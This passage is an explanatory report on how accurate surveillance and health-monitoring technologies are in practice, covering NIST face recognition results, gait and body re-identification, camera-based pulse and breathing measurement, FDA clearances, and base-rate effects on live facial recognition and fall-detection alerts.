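NIST updates its one-to-many test every few weeks or months. The test runs developers' algorithms on police mugshots, visa portraits and photographs from border crossings, and its largest mugshot gallery, or database, holds 12 million people. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, announced that it had come first in all the mugshot searches, including the one with 12 million people, and had cut its errors on the visa and border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. Singal reported in *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality* (2026) that TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American company, joined the leaders in September.

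An algorithm can rank well below first place and still make very few errors. In March 2025 the company Keyless came eleventh in a test that searched 1.6 million good mugshots for people in low-quality webcam pictures. Its algorithm put the right person first in 99.93% of searches, missing seven in 10,000, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. But the test used no threshold, so every search returned a candidate and the FPIR was 100%. The result is relevant to a detective who will look through the candidates, but of little use to a shop that wants automatic alerts.

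For automatic use, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to produce a chosen FPIR and compares the miss rates. Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score* gives the usual setting as 0.003, or three false matches in every 1,000 searches for absent people. With 12 million people in the gallery, the formula implies that an algorithm must confuse two strangers no more than about once in four billion comparisons to meet this setting. At a stricter setting of one in 1,000, the Japanese company NEC had a miss rate of only 0.15%, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). Readers also need the gallery size to judge how hard a test was, because an algorithm that produces one false match in 1,000 searches of a million faces would produce only about one in 100,000 searches of a 10,000-person watchlist at the same threshold.

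These results apply to still photographs, most of them taken by an official who could ask the person to face the camera. In one revision of its tests, NIST (2021) also removed profile views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs hanging on the wall behind the person, and the miss rates of all the algorithms fell. Removing them was reasonable in a test of recognition, because a tattoo of a face has no right answer. But a street camera also records T-shirts and posters, and its software has to handle them.

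The leaderboard does not represent everything on the market either. NIST tests algorithms, not the finished products that contain them, so the results leave out the camera, its position and the settings a customer chooses. Weak algorithms may also be missing. *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026) reports that in October 2026 NIST set a new minimum accuracy in one-to-one matching that newcomers must reach before entering the one-to-many test. The rule does not stop a shop from buying software that would fail it.

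### NIST's results on video

People in surveillance video rarely face the camera. They look down, move fast enough to blur, and may occupy only a small part of a compressed picture. But a video gives the software many frames to choose from. NIST's latest video test covered 31 algorithms from 11 developers. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) compares the best results from 2024 with the best from 2015 on the same footage.

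| Scene | People in gallery | Footage | False positives allowed | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-boarding gate | 48,000 | 18 minutes | 1 | 9% | under 0.5% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 48 minutes | 1 | 45% | under 0.5% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 10 hours | 10 | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 133 hours | 200 | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 48 hours | 10 | 35% | 5% |
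| Television journalism | 935 | 12 hours | 100 | 62% | 20% |

The improvement is very large. At a boarding gate, where people walk one at a time towards a webcam, recognising them from video is now about as easy as from photographs. A miss rate of 5% on a concourse is still some 70 times the rate Keyless achieved on webcam stills, although the two tests used different galleries and only the concourse test limited false positives. Television footage remains hard because the celebrities in it often have their heads turned well to one side, and in this test the stored pictures were uncontrolled too.

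The rows cannot be ranked by difficulty, because NIST allowed different numbers of false positives. The arena's 3% miss rate comes with 200 false positives, about three every two hours, from a gallery of only 480 people. With 4,800 people in the gallery, the same threshold would have produced roughly ten times as many. To avoid this, a venue would have to raise its threshold and miss more than 3%. Only 50 actors took part in the arena and concourse scenes, so a few people whose faces or habits made them hard to recognise could shift the result. The table also gives the best algorithm for each scene, which may differ between scenes. Hom and colleagues stress that results vary a good deal between algorithms.

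NIST's scoring rules favour the software by counting a person as found if any one search finds them. If a tracker loses a woman twice as she crosses the picture, it produces three tracks and the software runs three searches. In an example from Hom and colleagues, her own stored picture scores 1.6, 2.8 and 4.5 in the three searches, against a threshold of 4.0, and another woman outranks her in the first two. NIST counts this as a success. That is sensible for a watchlist, where one good alert is enough. But each additional track also gives a stranger another chance to produce a false match, so a poor tracker can raise the FPIR.

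NIST also tested recognition at long range, where turbulence in warm air distorts the picture. With a long lens, cooperative subjects, a gallery of 48,000 and an FPIR of 1%, recognition was possible at 300 metres even through strong turbulence, but it was much less accurate at 650 metres and beyond. That FPIR is more than three times as high as the rate usually set for photographs, and people trying to avoid a camera would not cooperate as these subjects did.

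### Matching clothing and build between cameras

A tracker follows a person within one camera's view. Re-identification links that track to one from another camera, typically by comparing the whole body. The method is much the same as for faces. Developers train a network on pictures of the same people from several cameras to give similar embeddings to pictures of one person from the front, side and back. The software then searches the second camera's tracks for the embedding closest to that of the first track. The linked sightings have no name attached, but if a camera on the route recorded a usable face, a face search can supply a name for all of them, including any linked by mistake.

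Most of the information in a distant picture of a body comes from clothing, so re-identification works best over minutes or hours, before people change, and when they are dressed differently from one another. It works badly for football supporters in team shirts, and would also work badly on a ward where the nurses wear one uniform and the patients wear identical gowns. It can also fail when someone takes off a coat indoors, or when a second camera has different colour settings or films from above and records mainly heads and shoulders. Researchers have trained networks to disregard clothing and rely on build and posture, but build and posture are less distinctive.

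The database-size formula applies here as well, with a much larger *p*. If the software wrongly matches two strangers once in 1,000 comparisons, and 20,000 people pass the second camera in a day, a false match is practically certain. An operator can narrow the search to the period in which someone leaving the first camera could have reached the second. If 400 people passed the second camera in that period, the chance of a false match falls to about 33%. Errors also accumulate along a route. If each link between cameras is right 90% of the time, a route with four links is entirely right only 66% of the time.

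### Recognising people by their walk and whole body

Gait recognition identifies people by the way they walk. The software extracts the person's outline or skeleton from each frame, and a network converts a sequence of these into an embedding. The sequence must cover at least one complete stride, which takes about a second, and include enough frames to show how the limbs move. A camera that analyses one frame a second, like the one LookDeep uses in hospitals, would record only one or two positions per stride, too few for gait recognition.

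Gait is useful because it can be seen from behind and without fine detail. But it changes with shoes, injuries, heavy bags, walking speed and the ground, and a long coat hides much of the movement. A walk also looks very different from the front than from the side. Someone standing still has no gait to measure, but software can still use their body shape. It estimates the proportions of the trunk and limbs, often by fitting a three-dimensional model to the picture. However, many people have similar proportions, and loose clothing makes the estimate less accurate.

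Since each of these cues can fail, long-range systems combine them. A simple way is a weighted sum:

combined score = w₁ × face score + w₂ × gait score + w₃ × body score

The developer first has to put the three scores on the same scale, and should give the face score less weight when the face is blurred or turned away. Otherwise a nearly meaningless face score can outweigh a good match on gait.

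Much of the work on such systems comes from BRIAR, a four-year research programme of the US intelligence agencies. It aims to identify people from more than 300 metres away, and from watchtowers and drones, according to AFCEA, a defence technology association. *Long-Range Biometric Identification in Real World Scenarios* (2024) argues that relying mainly on the face limits accuracy at such distances. It sets out separate tests for gait, drone footage and video with no full view of the face. Separate tests are useful because a good average can hide failure in the cases a customer bought the system for.

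*Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025) presents FarSight, a system that reduces the effects of turbulence on the picture and combines face, gait and body shape. Its one-to-one verification rate was 34.1 percentage points higher than an earlier version's, at a threshold that accepts one stranger in 1,000. The share of searches with the right person among the first 20 candidates rose by 17.8%. In searches for people who may not be in the gallery, misses fell by 34.3% with the false positive identification rate (FPIR) held at 1%.

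These gains are considerable, but a rise of 34 points could end anywhere between 34% and 100%. The one-to-one threshold is also far too lenient for searching. NIST's long-range galleries contain 559 people on average, and with *p* at one in 1,000, about 43% of searches for people not in such a gallery would still return a match. Twenty people picked at random from a gallery of that size would include the right person 3.6% of the time. The miss rate at an FPIR of 1% is the most relevant figure for surveillance, because it allows for people who are not in the database. FarSight has also taken part in NIST's video evaluation, but that tests only faces, not gait, body shape or clothing, so it does not independently check the combined system.

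Combining cues helps most when they fail at different times, for example when someone turns their face away but keeps walking. Distance weakens all of them. *Data insights covariate analysis IARPA BRIAR dataset multimodal biometric recognition*, a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, compared outdoor videos with indoor images and recordings of people walking, and tested whether factors such as temperature, wind, sunshine and turbulence could predict a system's scores. Image resolution and distance to the camera predicted accuracy best. A buyer who can move a camera closer or fit a longer lens may therefore gain more from doing so than from adding gait recognition to a distant camera.

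## Measuring pulse and breathing with a camera

Each heartbeat pushes blood into the small vessels of the skin. Haemoglobin, the red pigment in blood, absorbs light, so the skin reflects slightly less light just after a beat than just before it. The pulse also deforms the network of tiny vessels, according to *Validation of web-based remote photoplethysmography for heart rate measurement*. People can't see the difference in reflected light, but a camera can record it from across a room. Measuring the pulse with a camera is called remote photoplethysmography.

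Most systems measure breathing by tracking the rise and fall of the chest and counting the cycles, so they need a view of the chest but not of bare skin.

### From skin colour to beats per minute

The software finds the face, selects areas of skin such as the cheeks, and averages the red, green and blue values of their pixels. In a single pixel, the camera's random noise is larger than the pulse signal. Averaging 10,000 pixels reduces independent noise about a hundredfold but preserves the pulse signal, because it affects all the pixels together.

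This gives three numbers per frame. The pulse is strongest in green, and the earliest method used green alone. But a flickering lamp or a turning head can change the green value much more than a heartbeat does, so later methods combine the colours. In one widely used method, POS (short for "plane orthogonal to skin"), the software divides each colour by its own average over a short period, so that *R*, *G* and *B* all stay close to 1. It then calculates:

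S₁ = G − B

S₂ = G + B − 2R

pulse signal = S₁ + (σ₁ ÷ σ₂) × S₂

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of S₁ and S₂, which measure how much each varies. If the room light dims by 1%, all three colours fall to 0.99 but S₁ and S₂ stay at 0, so the dimming has no effect. A heartbeat changes the colours unequally. If it lowers green by 0.006, blue by 0.004 and red by 0.002, S₁ falls by 0.002 and S₂ by 0.006, so adding them strengthens the signal.

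Shine on the skin has the opposite effect. When a turning head reflects more light from a white lamp, every colour gains the same amount of light, but blue rises by the largest proportion because skin reflects the least blue. Green might rise by 0.008, blue by 0.010 and red by 0.005. S₁ then falls by 0.002 while S₂ rises by 0.008. If shine causes most of the variation, σ₁ ÷ σ₂ is about 0.25 and the two terms cancel.

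The software next removes frequencies that can't be a pulse, keeping perhaps 0.7 to 3 cycles a second, or 42 to 180 beats a minute. A Fourier transform shows how strong each remaining frequency is, and the software takes the strongest. A peak at 1.2 cycles a second means a pulse of 72 beats a minute. One minute of video can separate frequencies one beat a minute apart, but ten seconds can separate only frequencies at least six beats a minute apart, unless the software interpolates or times individual beats. The software also has to analyse more than two frames per heartbeat, so a system that analyses one frame a second, like LookDeep's, can't measure a pulse.

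Even a video of a pillow has a strongest frequency, and a patient who rocks once a second may produce a peak at 60 beats a minute. Developers therefore add a quality check that rejects recordings without a clear peak. The strictness of this check affects both how often the system gives a reading and how accurate its readings appear.

### Neural networks and infrared cameras

A neural network can replace the fixed formula. Developers train it on videos paired with simultaneous readings from a finger sensor or an electrocardiogram (ECG), which measures the heart's electrical activity. The network learns which parts of the picture and which changes predict the pulse. DeepPhys, an early design, has two branches. One processes the differences between successive frames, and the other processes the face's appearance to give more weight to useful areas of skin.

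*The reliability of remote photoplethysmography under low illumination and elevated heart rates* (Acharya, Saakyan and colleagues, 2025) compares four networks with four formula-based methods. It uses two older datasets and a new one recorded for the study, CHILL, which covers 45 people in bright and dim light, at rest and after exercise. The table gives average errors in beats a minute for some of the methods.

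| Method | PURE | COHFACE | CHILL |
|---|---|---|---|
| POS | 7.5 | 11.8 | 1.1 |
| PhysNet (network) | 4.0 | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| DeepPhys (network) | 3.1 | 4.4 | 9.1 |
| Always guessing the average heart rate | 15.6 | 9.7 | 10.8 |

POS was the best of the eight methods on CHILL, but on COHFACE it did worse than guessing, probably because COHFACE's videos are heavily compressed. Compression saves space by discarding small colour changes that viewers won't notice, including those caused by the pulse. A network trained on compressed video can learn to use what remains.

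Like person detectors, these networks don't always work on new kinds of footage. When Acharya and colleagues trained them on one of the older datasets and tested them on CHILL, a network called TS-CAN had an average error of about one beat a minute, but another, rPPGNet, had an average error of 15 to 18, again worse than guessing.

Dim light mattered less than expected on CHILL, but "dim" meant 140 lux, which is enough to read by, and the camera was good, with a large sensor. Neither POS nor an ordinary colour camera works in a dark bedroom. Systems for night use, such as Oxevision, light the room with infrared, which patients can't see. An infrared picture usually has only one channel, so the software can't cancel movement by comparing colours. Haemoglobin also absorbs little infrared light, which makes the pulse signal smaller, but chest movement shows up about as well in infrared as in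 daylight.

### Accuracy in clinical studies

Clinical studies usually report the mean difference between the camera's readings and those of a reference device, along with the limits of agreement, the range that should contain about 95% of the differences. The limits show how far off a single reading may be. The mean difference can be near zero even when individual errors are large, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

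*Clinical validation of non-contact vital signs in an emergency department setting* (Padaki, Zarzour and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in Houston of software from the American company Presage, using two phones and a webcam. The 111 subjects were hospital employees and patients' friends and relatives, not patients needing care, and they sat still facing the cameras. *Clinical Validation of rPPG-Enabled Contactless Pulse Rate Monitoring Software* (Chin, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in Hong Kong of people with heart disease, also seated and at rest. Several of the researchers in the Hong Kong study work for PanopticAI, which makes the software they tested.

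Two Dutch studies allowed patients to move. For *Accuracy of remote, video-based supraventricular tachycardia detection* (2025), Cramer, van Esch and colleagues filmed people before and after cardioversion, an electric shock that restores a normal heart rhythm. For *Clinical validation of video-based vital sign monitoring in the intensive care unit* (2026), they filmed 35 intensive care patients for up to 24 hours each. Both studies used POS and a camera about two metres from the face. All four studies used an ECG as the reference for heart rate.

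| Setting | Study | People | Mean difference (beats a minute) | Limits of agreement | No usable reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers sitting still | Padaki and colleagues | 111 | 0.5 | about −2.7 to 3.7 | 17% of attempts |
| Heart patients at rest | Chin and colleagues | 47 | 0.2 | −5.4 to 5.8 | about 32% of clips |
| After cardioversion, normal rhythm | Cramer and colleagues | 40 | 1.2 | −8.6 to 11.0 | 16% of time |
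| Cardioversion patients, abnormal rhythm | Cramer and colleagues | 51 | −7.5 | −35.8 to 20.9 | 10% of time |
| Intensive care | Cramer and colleagues | 35 | 2.1 | −33.6 to 37.7 | 33% of time |

The limits for Houston are estimated from the study's typical error of 1.6 beats. The Hong Kong share is based on 817 analysed clips out of an assumed 1,200 (50 people, two devices each, twelve clips per device). The last column combines different kinds of failure. In Houston the software gave no reading, while in the Dutch studies the researchers excluded periods when, for example, staff blocked the view or the room was too dark.

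In intensive care, when the ECG showed 90 beats per minute, the camera could show anywhere from about 56 to 128, though 82% of camera readings were within five beats per minute of the ECG. Cramer and colleagues judged 99.3% of the readings unlikely to lead to wrong treatment. That figure includes the 12% of readings that were more than 20% off but would not have changed treatment under the study's rules. The figure also depends on where the researchers drew the lines between normal and abnormal heart rates, as they acknowledge.

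Breathing measurements were less accurate in intensive care. The mean difference was −2.4 breaths a minute, with limits from −14.3 to 9.5, and only 64% of readings were within three breaths of the reference. About one reading in eight could have led to unnecessary treatment or hidden an abnormal rate. The reference may have caused some of these errors, because for patients breathing on their own the bedside monitor measured electrical changes across the chest, which movement also disturbs. In Houston, where the reference was exhaled carbon dioxide, the software gave a breathing rate in 94% of attempts, and 89% of those rates were within two breaths of the reference.

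### Why missing readings matter

A system can reduce its average error by giving no reading in difficult cases. Suppose 60 of 100 pulse readings are wrong by two beats per minute and the other 40 by 25. The average error is 11.2 beats per minute. If a quality check rejects those 40, the average falls to two, although the system measures pulse no better than before.

An earlier study of 15 intensive care patients had limits of agreement of only −6.4 to 2.5 beats, according to Cramer and colleagues, but its researchers used a quality filter that removed 46.8% of the heart rate data. The 2026 study had no such filter, which explains at least part of its much wider limits. The filter is still safer for a nurse, because a blank screen is better than a wrong number. A buyer needs to know both the error and how often the screen will be blank.

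In Houston, 96% of the heart rates that the software returned were within three beats per minute of the ECG. Of the 333 attempts, 266 (80%) produced a reading this accurate. When the FDA (2026), the US regulator of medical devices, cleared the software, it published error figures for the two phones, based on the 96 and 92 readings that they produced from 111 people. In a second test of 99 people, the iPhone's error after they had raised their heart rates was calculated from 59 readings.

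Readings are missing more often when a patient moves, turns away or lies in the dark. These conditions are more likely with a restless or collapsed patient than with one sitting quietly for a test, so the gaps matter more than they would if they occurred at random.

### Movement, bedding, rhythm and illness

Movement was the main cause of error in intensive care. Substantial movement made the odds of a large breathing error nearly eight times as high, and slight movement more than tripled them. For heart rate, substantial movement made the odds about two and a half times as high.

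A sheet may move with the chest and leave the breathing signal intact, but a thick duvet can hide it. A fan that moves the sheet could also create a false breathing signal. If patients pull the covers over their heads, the camera can't see the skin it needs to measure their pulse. The clinical studies don't establish how common these errors are, because researchers either tested people sitting in chairs or excluded periods when the chest was out of sight.

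An irregular heartbeat spreads the signal over several frequencies and makes some pulses too weak to detect. In the cardioversion study, 91% of camera readings during normal rhythm were within five beats per minute of the ECG, but only 49% were during abnormal rhythm, and the camera tended to read too low. Some of the disagreement arises because not every heartbeat produces a measurable pulse. Chin and colleagues found extra heartbeats that appeared on the ECG but pushed too little blood to produce a pulse at the finger sensor or the face. For one patient, the camera reading stayed at about 72 beats per minute while the ECG reading varied between 72 and 100.

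Software can still use an irregular pulse as a warning. A classifier in the cardioversion study detected 92% of abnormal rhythms and wrongly flagged 13% of normal ones. Nearly three quarters of the one-minute recordings showed an abnormal rhythm, far more than would be expected on an ordinary ward.

Readings in intensive care were also worse when the heart rate was above 100 or the patient was receiving norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Narrower vessels carry less blood to the skin, which weakens the signal. The body may also narrow them without the drug when a patient deteriorates, so camera measurements may become less reliable at that point. Cramer and colleagues suggest that software could treat the loss of signal as a warning. That might work if the software could tell whether the signal was lost because circulation was failing or because the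 patient had rolled over.

### Skin tone

Melanin, the pigment that darkens skin, lies in the outer layer, above the vessels that carry the pulse, so light passes through it both entering and leaving the skin. According to *Sources of Inaccuracy in Photoplethysmography for Continuous Cardiovascular Monitoring*, melanin in this layer absorbs 100 to 1,000 times as much light as the layer below, which contains none. Melanin absorbs ultraviolet light most and visible light steadily less towards red, so it weakens green light more than red.

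*Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality*, a study of contact sensors, points out that heart rate depends on the shape of the pulse wave, not its height, so a weaker signal can still give the correct rate. But a camera two metres away collects much less light from the skin than a sensor pressed against it. Once the pulse is weaker than the camera's noise, the strongest frequency in the signal may come from the noise.

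Early methods were much less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. *CardiacMamba* (2026) compares several methods on EquiPleth, a dataset of 91 people, 14 of them with dark skin. CHROM, a forerunner of POS, had an average error 5.0 beats a minute larger for people with dark skin than for people with light skin. The gap was 4.4 for independent component analysis, which separates the colour channels into unrelated signals, and 2.2 for PhysNet. Systems that add radar, which measures the movement of the chest wall and doesn't depend on skin colour, reduced it to 0.7 and, in CardiacMamba itself, 0.3. With only 14 people in the dark-skinned group, one or two unusual cases could change these figures a lot, but the older methods' gaps are too large to ignore.

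Most clinical studies have had too few dark-skinned patients to measure a gap in accuracy between skin tones. They usually record skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I, very fair, to type VI, very dark. All 35 intensive care patients were type I or II, and all the Hong Kong patients were type III or IV. The cardioversion study had one patient of type VI, whom Cramer and colleagues excluded because the signal was too poor. This made the published error figures look better, because they omit the system's failure on the only patient with very dark skin.

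The Houston study is much more informative, since 54 of its 111 subjects were type V or VI. The FDA summary describes performance as consistent across skin tones, but Padaki and colleagues don't break down the 55 missing heart rates by skin tone. If all of them had come from the 54 people with the darkest skin, a third of those people's attempts would have failed, and the average error would have been just as small. This worst case is unlikely, and counting the missing heart rates by skin tone would rule it out.

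Researchers can't fill the gap by estimating skin tone from old videos. *SAMA* (2026) tried this on five public datasets using the individual typology angle, a measure of skin colour in which lower values mean darker skin. Participants in the PURE dataset are light-skinned, but their median angle was −46°, and researchers studying oxygen sensors have counted anything below −30° as dark skin. The PURE videos are dim, and exposure affected the result more than skin tone did. Researchers therefore need to measure skin tone with an instrument when they record the video.

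Better lighting should help. Cramer and colleagues cite a study that found good performance on dark skin with at least 100 lux of light or with infrared, which melanin absorbs only weakly. Software can also adapt the way it extracts the pulse signal to skin tone. Saikia, Gupta and colleagues (2026) do this in *A Skin-Tone-Aware Dual-Representation Remote Photoplethysmography Framework for Contactless Respiratory Rate Estimation*, and have recorded a new Indian dataset. Their method estimates breathing from the pulse signal instead of from chest movement, and in any such method skin tone affects the breathing estimate too.

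### What regulators have cleared

By July 2026, the FDA had made 13 decisions in favour of software that estimates pulse or breathing from video, from seven companies, according to *TPLC*, its register of devices. Software in this category is "not intended to independently direct therapy". Clearance usually means the FDA considers a product substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Presage and PanopticAI both used Oxehealth's software, part of the Oxevision system, for that comparison.

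| Product and date | Cleared for | Pulse range (beats a minute) | Breathing range (breaths a minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxehealth Vital Signs, August 2025 | People aged 12 and over, alone in a room and still | 50–130 | 8–39 |
| PanopticAI Vital Signs, May 2026 | Adults aged 18 to 60, still | 50–130 | 6–34 |
| Presage SmartSpectra, June 2026 | Healthy people aged 18 to 70 at routine checks | 50–150 | 8–26 |

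All three clearances are for spot checks. None covers patients who need critical care or continuous monitoring of vital signs, and none allows staff to rely on the software alone to check a person's health. The FDA (2026) also rules out using PanopticAI's product to detect apnoea, a pause in breathing. Presage's clearance excludes anyone who has been admitted to hospital, which fits the evidence from Houston, where nobody tested was ill.

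Oxehealth's clearance of August 2025 added reports of 24-hour trends, according to the FDA documents in Innolitics' *Vital Signs*. Staff can use the reports to review past changes in the readings. A continuous alarm would have to measure the pulse all the time, including when the patient moves, and alert staff automatically. The company's supporting test had 30 subjects, with average errors below three beats and two breaths a minute in every group by age, sex, skin tone and body mass. If the subjects were spread evenly over six skin types, there would be five of each. In February, the FDA (2026) granted a further clearance that covered a change of operating system and again excluded continuous monitoring.

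Oxevision's alerts concern where patients are and what they are doing, such as spending a long time in the bathroom, according to *Economic evaluation of a vision-based patient monitoring and management system* (2022). The CQC review found that one monitoring system had been registered in Britain and Europe as a Class IIa (medium-risk) medical device since 2018. Two others did not need registration for their uses, and the status of the rest was unclear.

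The measurement ranges also limit what staff can learn from a reading in an emergency. None of the three products is cleared to measure a breathing rate of four breaths a minute or a pulse of 160 beats a minute. If the software gives no reading, the nurse can't tell from the screen whether the patient has stopped breathing or only turned over, so the nurse has to go into the room.

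## What an accuracy figure means in daily use

A fall detector that catches 95% of falls can still be wrong in nearly all of its alerts. This depends on how often patients fall and how often the software raises an alert when nobody has fallen. If *b* is the base rate, the share of cases in which the thing sought is present, then

precision = (b × sensitivity) ÷ (b × sensitivity + (1 − b) × false positive rate)

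The expression before the division sign gives the correct alerts, and the one after it gives all alerts. When the base rate is very low, nearly every case could produce a false alert, so even a tiny false positive rate can produce more false alerts than correct ones. Wanted people in a crowd and falls on a ward are both rare enough for this to happen.

### A busy street

In March 2026 the National Physical Laboratory published its test of Corsight Apollo 4, a live facial recognition system. The footage dates from the summer of 2022, when 401 volunteers joined the crowds at five police deployments on Oxford Street, at Piccadilly Circus and in Cardiff. The volunteers, aged 12 to 76, came from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. Each walked past the cameras about ten times and had a barcode scanned each time, so the testers had a log of 3,988 walks to compare with the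 software's output.

The laboratory ran the footage through the software twice. For the first run, the watchlist contained a photograph of every volunteer and the roughly 180,000 custody photographs, called "filler". This run gave the true positive identification rate (TPIR). For the second run, the watchlist contained only the filler, so any alert for a volunteer was false. This run gave the false positive identification rate (FPIR). The testers divided the FPIR by ten to estimate the rate for a watchlist of 18,000, about the size the Metropolitan Police uses.

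Suppose 24,000 people (the estimated crowd on the first day on Oxford Street) pass the camera, and five of them are on a watchlist of 18,000.

| Threshold | TPIR | False alert rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1 in 830 | 4.7 | 29 | 14% |
| 55 | 89.3% | 1 in 5,700 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 51% |
| 60 | 86.7% | 1 in 20,000 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 78% |

Raising the threshold from 45 to 60 removes about 28 false alerts a day but means missing one more wanted person roughly every three days. The College of Policing suggests that the false alert rate should be below 1 in 1,000 in most operations. A system at that limit would raise 24 false alerts here, so even if it caught all five wanted people, 24 of its 29 alerts would be wrong.

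The number of wanted people is an assumption, and precision changes a great deal with it.

| People on the watchlist who pass | Precision at 45 | Precision at 55 | Precision at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 3% | 17% | 42% |
| 5 | 14% | 51% | 78% |
| 15 | 33% | 76% | 92% |

The last row is closest to London's average, since the Metropolitan Police recorded about 15 alerts for every 24,000 faces in 2026, but the rate varies widely between places. The system raised 20 alerts among 10,605 faces at Walthamstow Central on 18 June, and one among 28,189 at Leicester Square on 6 August. The rate was more than 50 times as high in Walthamstow, although the threshold was the same and the watchlists differed in size by only ten pictures. Officers confirmed all 21 alerts as correct. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) shows a similar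 contrast, with eight alerts among 7,397 faces in the city centre on 5 January and two among 12,113 at the airport nine days later.

The false alert rates in the Corsight test are also uncertain, because they are based on very few events. The software raised 48 false alerts at threshold 45, seven at 55 and two at 60. Three people caused all seven at 55, and one person caused both at 60. Without that person, the measured rate at 60 would have been zero. If the true rate at 55 were two standard errors above the estimate, there would be about ten false alerts on the example street instead of four, and precision would fall to about 30%.

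The laboratory measured the TPIR much more precisely, but the average hides differences between people. If every volunteer had the same 89% chance of being recognised on each of ten walks, the standard deviation of their personal rates would be about 10 percentage points. The published standard error implies about 18, so some people were probably consistently harder for the software to recognise than others.

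### A hospital ward

The base rate is even lower for falls. A Korean study found 1.286 falls per 1,000 patient-days. Suppose a hypothetical detector catches 95% of falls and raises one false alert per patient every two days. Over 1,000 patient-days at that fall rate, it would detect about 1.2 falls and raise 500 false alerts, so only about one alert in 410 would be real. A ward of 28 patients would have 14 false alerts a day and about one fall every four weeks.

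This detector would do extremely well in an ordinary test. If it analysed ten-second clips, it would process 8,640 per patient per day, so one false alert every two days would be a false positive rate of one in 17,280 clips, or 0.006%. The invented care home detector in the first section had a false positive rate of 1% at its higher threshold, which on continuous video would produce about 86 false alerts per patient per day. It reached 90% precision only because falls made up a tenth of the test clips.

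Higher sensitivity would barely change the precision. A detector that caught every fall would find only one more fall on this ward about every 18 months. For half of its alerts to be real, it could raise only one false alert per patient about every 800 days. Monitoring only high-risk patients would raise the precision, but it would still be low. If these patients fell ten times as often, the detector would find about 12 falls per 1,000 patient-days among 512 alerts, a precision of 2.4%.

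Whether one real alert in 410 is tolerable depends on how long each alert takes to check. If staff can dismiss a false alert by glancing at a screen for ten seconds, they spend a little over an hour on checks for each fall detected. If each check requires a two-minute walk to the room and back, they spend nearly 14 hours.

### Test conditions and street conditions

Both calculations assume that the error rates from a test also apply in daily use. All five days of the Corsight test were bright and sunny. The volunteers could wear hats and sunglasses, but the organisers told them to walk through the zone of recognition and not to look down at their phones. The National Physical Laboratory used watchlist photographs taken the same day, indoors and in even light, whereas a real watchlist may include old photographs. A wanted person who notices the police van may also turn away or cross the road.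 The laboratory acknowledges that people in a real crowd may avoid showing their faces, and that it focused on faces the system processed.

Even in these good conditions, the TPIR at threshold 55 ranged from 84% to 93% between days. On Oxford Street it was 84% on 7 July, 91% a week later and 85% two days after that. Different volunteers came each day, which may explain some of the variation. The rest could come from changes in light, crowd density or camera position. The test cannot show how the software would perform on a wet December evening.

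The false alert rate also depends on how many people on the watchlist resemble the passers-by. The laboratory's filler had equal numbers of men and women and of Asian, Black and white people. A real watchlist may consist largely of young men, so the rate in the street could be higher or lower than in the test, depending on who walks past.

### Blurred and low-resolution faces

Retrospective searches often start from much worse pictures than a well-placed police camera takes. To measure the effect of poor image quality, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, generated artificial faces and altered their brightness, contrast, sharpness, resolution and pose by controlled amounts. They used a freely available recognition network, at its recommended threshold, to search for 167 faces at a time in a gallery of 167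 that included about half of the people searched for. They repeated the experiment 256 times with new samples.

Blur and low resolution increased misses the most. False matches were most common when the picture was close to its original quality, probably because blur lowers all similarity scores, including those between strangers, so fewer pairs of strangers reach a fixed threshold. Low contrast and excessive brightness were exceptions and could produce many false matches. The highest miss rate was about 20 times the highest false match rate. The researchers made the software process pictures in which it could not find a face, which probably increased misses.

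These results suggest that a live system with a fixed threshold usually produces no alert when the picture of a wanted person is blurred. In a search without a threshold, blur may instead cause the system to rank strangers above the right person.

*Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a study of how well people match low-resolution faces, cites evidence that heavy blur or very low resolution can also raise the FPIR. This differs from the result of Cuellar and colleagues, but each result may be right for different software. If a network produces similar embeddings for all badly blurred faces, it will give higher similarity scores to blurred images of different people. A police force therefore needs to test its own software on poor-quality images.

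*Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) combines nine galleries with four levels of picture quality, the worst of which leaves only about five pixels between the eyes. Picture quality affected the results far more than the composition of the gallery did, but the galleries held thousands of people, not millions.

Software can also try to repair the picture. *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition* (Ugail, Alawar and Zehi, 2025) used an image generator to restore damaged pictures of 3,000 people. Correct recognition rose from 29.1% to 84.5% over 24,000 attempts. Two of the three researchers work for the Dubai Police. The gain is large, but the pictures came from a public collection of press photographs, mostly of well-known people, and the generator's training data may have included some of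 those people. The generator also adds detail that the camera did not record. Before using such a tool, police would need to know how often the added detail makes a picture match the wrong person. Editing a picture by hand can introduce the same problem. Cuellar and colleagues cite an officer who pasted facial features from sharper pictures onto a suspect's poor photograph before searching a database.

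They nevertheless conclude that facial recognition remains much more accurate than many traditional forensic methods, even with poor pictures. They give it a false positive rate of one in a million and a miss rate of 0.06% on good pictures, compared with one in 1,000 and 7.5% for fingerprint examiners. These rates are for a single comparison, and a search of the British custody database makes 19 million comparisons. An examiner who compares ten prints at the quoted rate has only about a 1% chance of a false match, so a facial recognition search can be less reliable than a fingerprint examination even though each comparison is more accurate.

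### Staged and real falls

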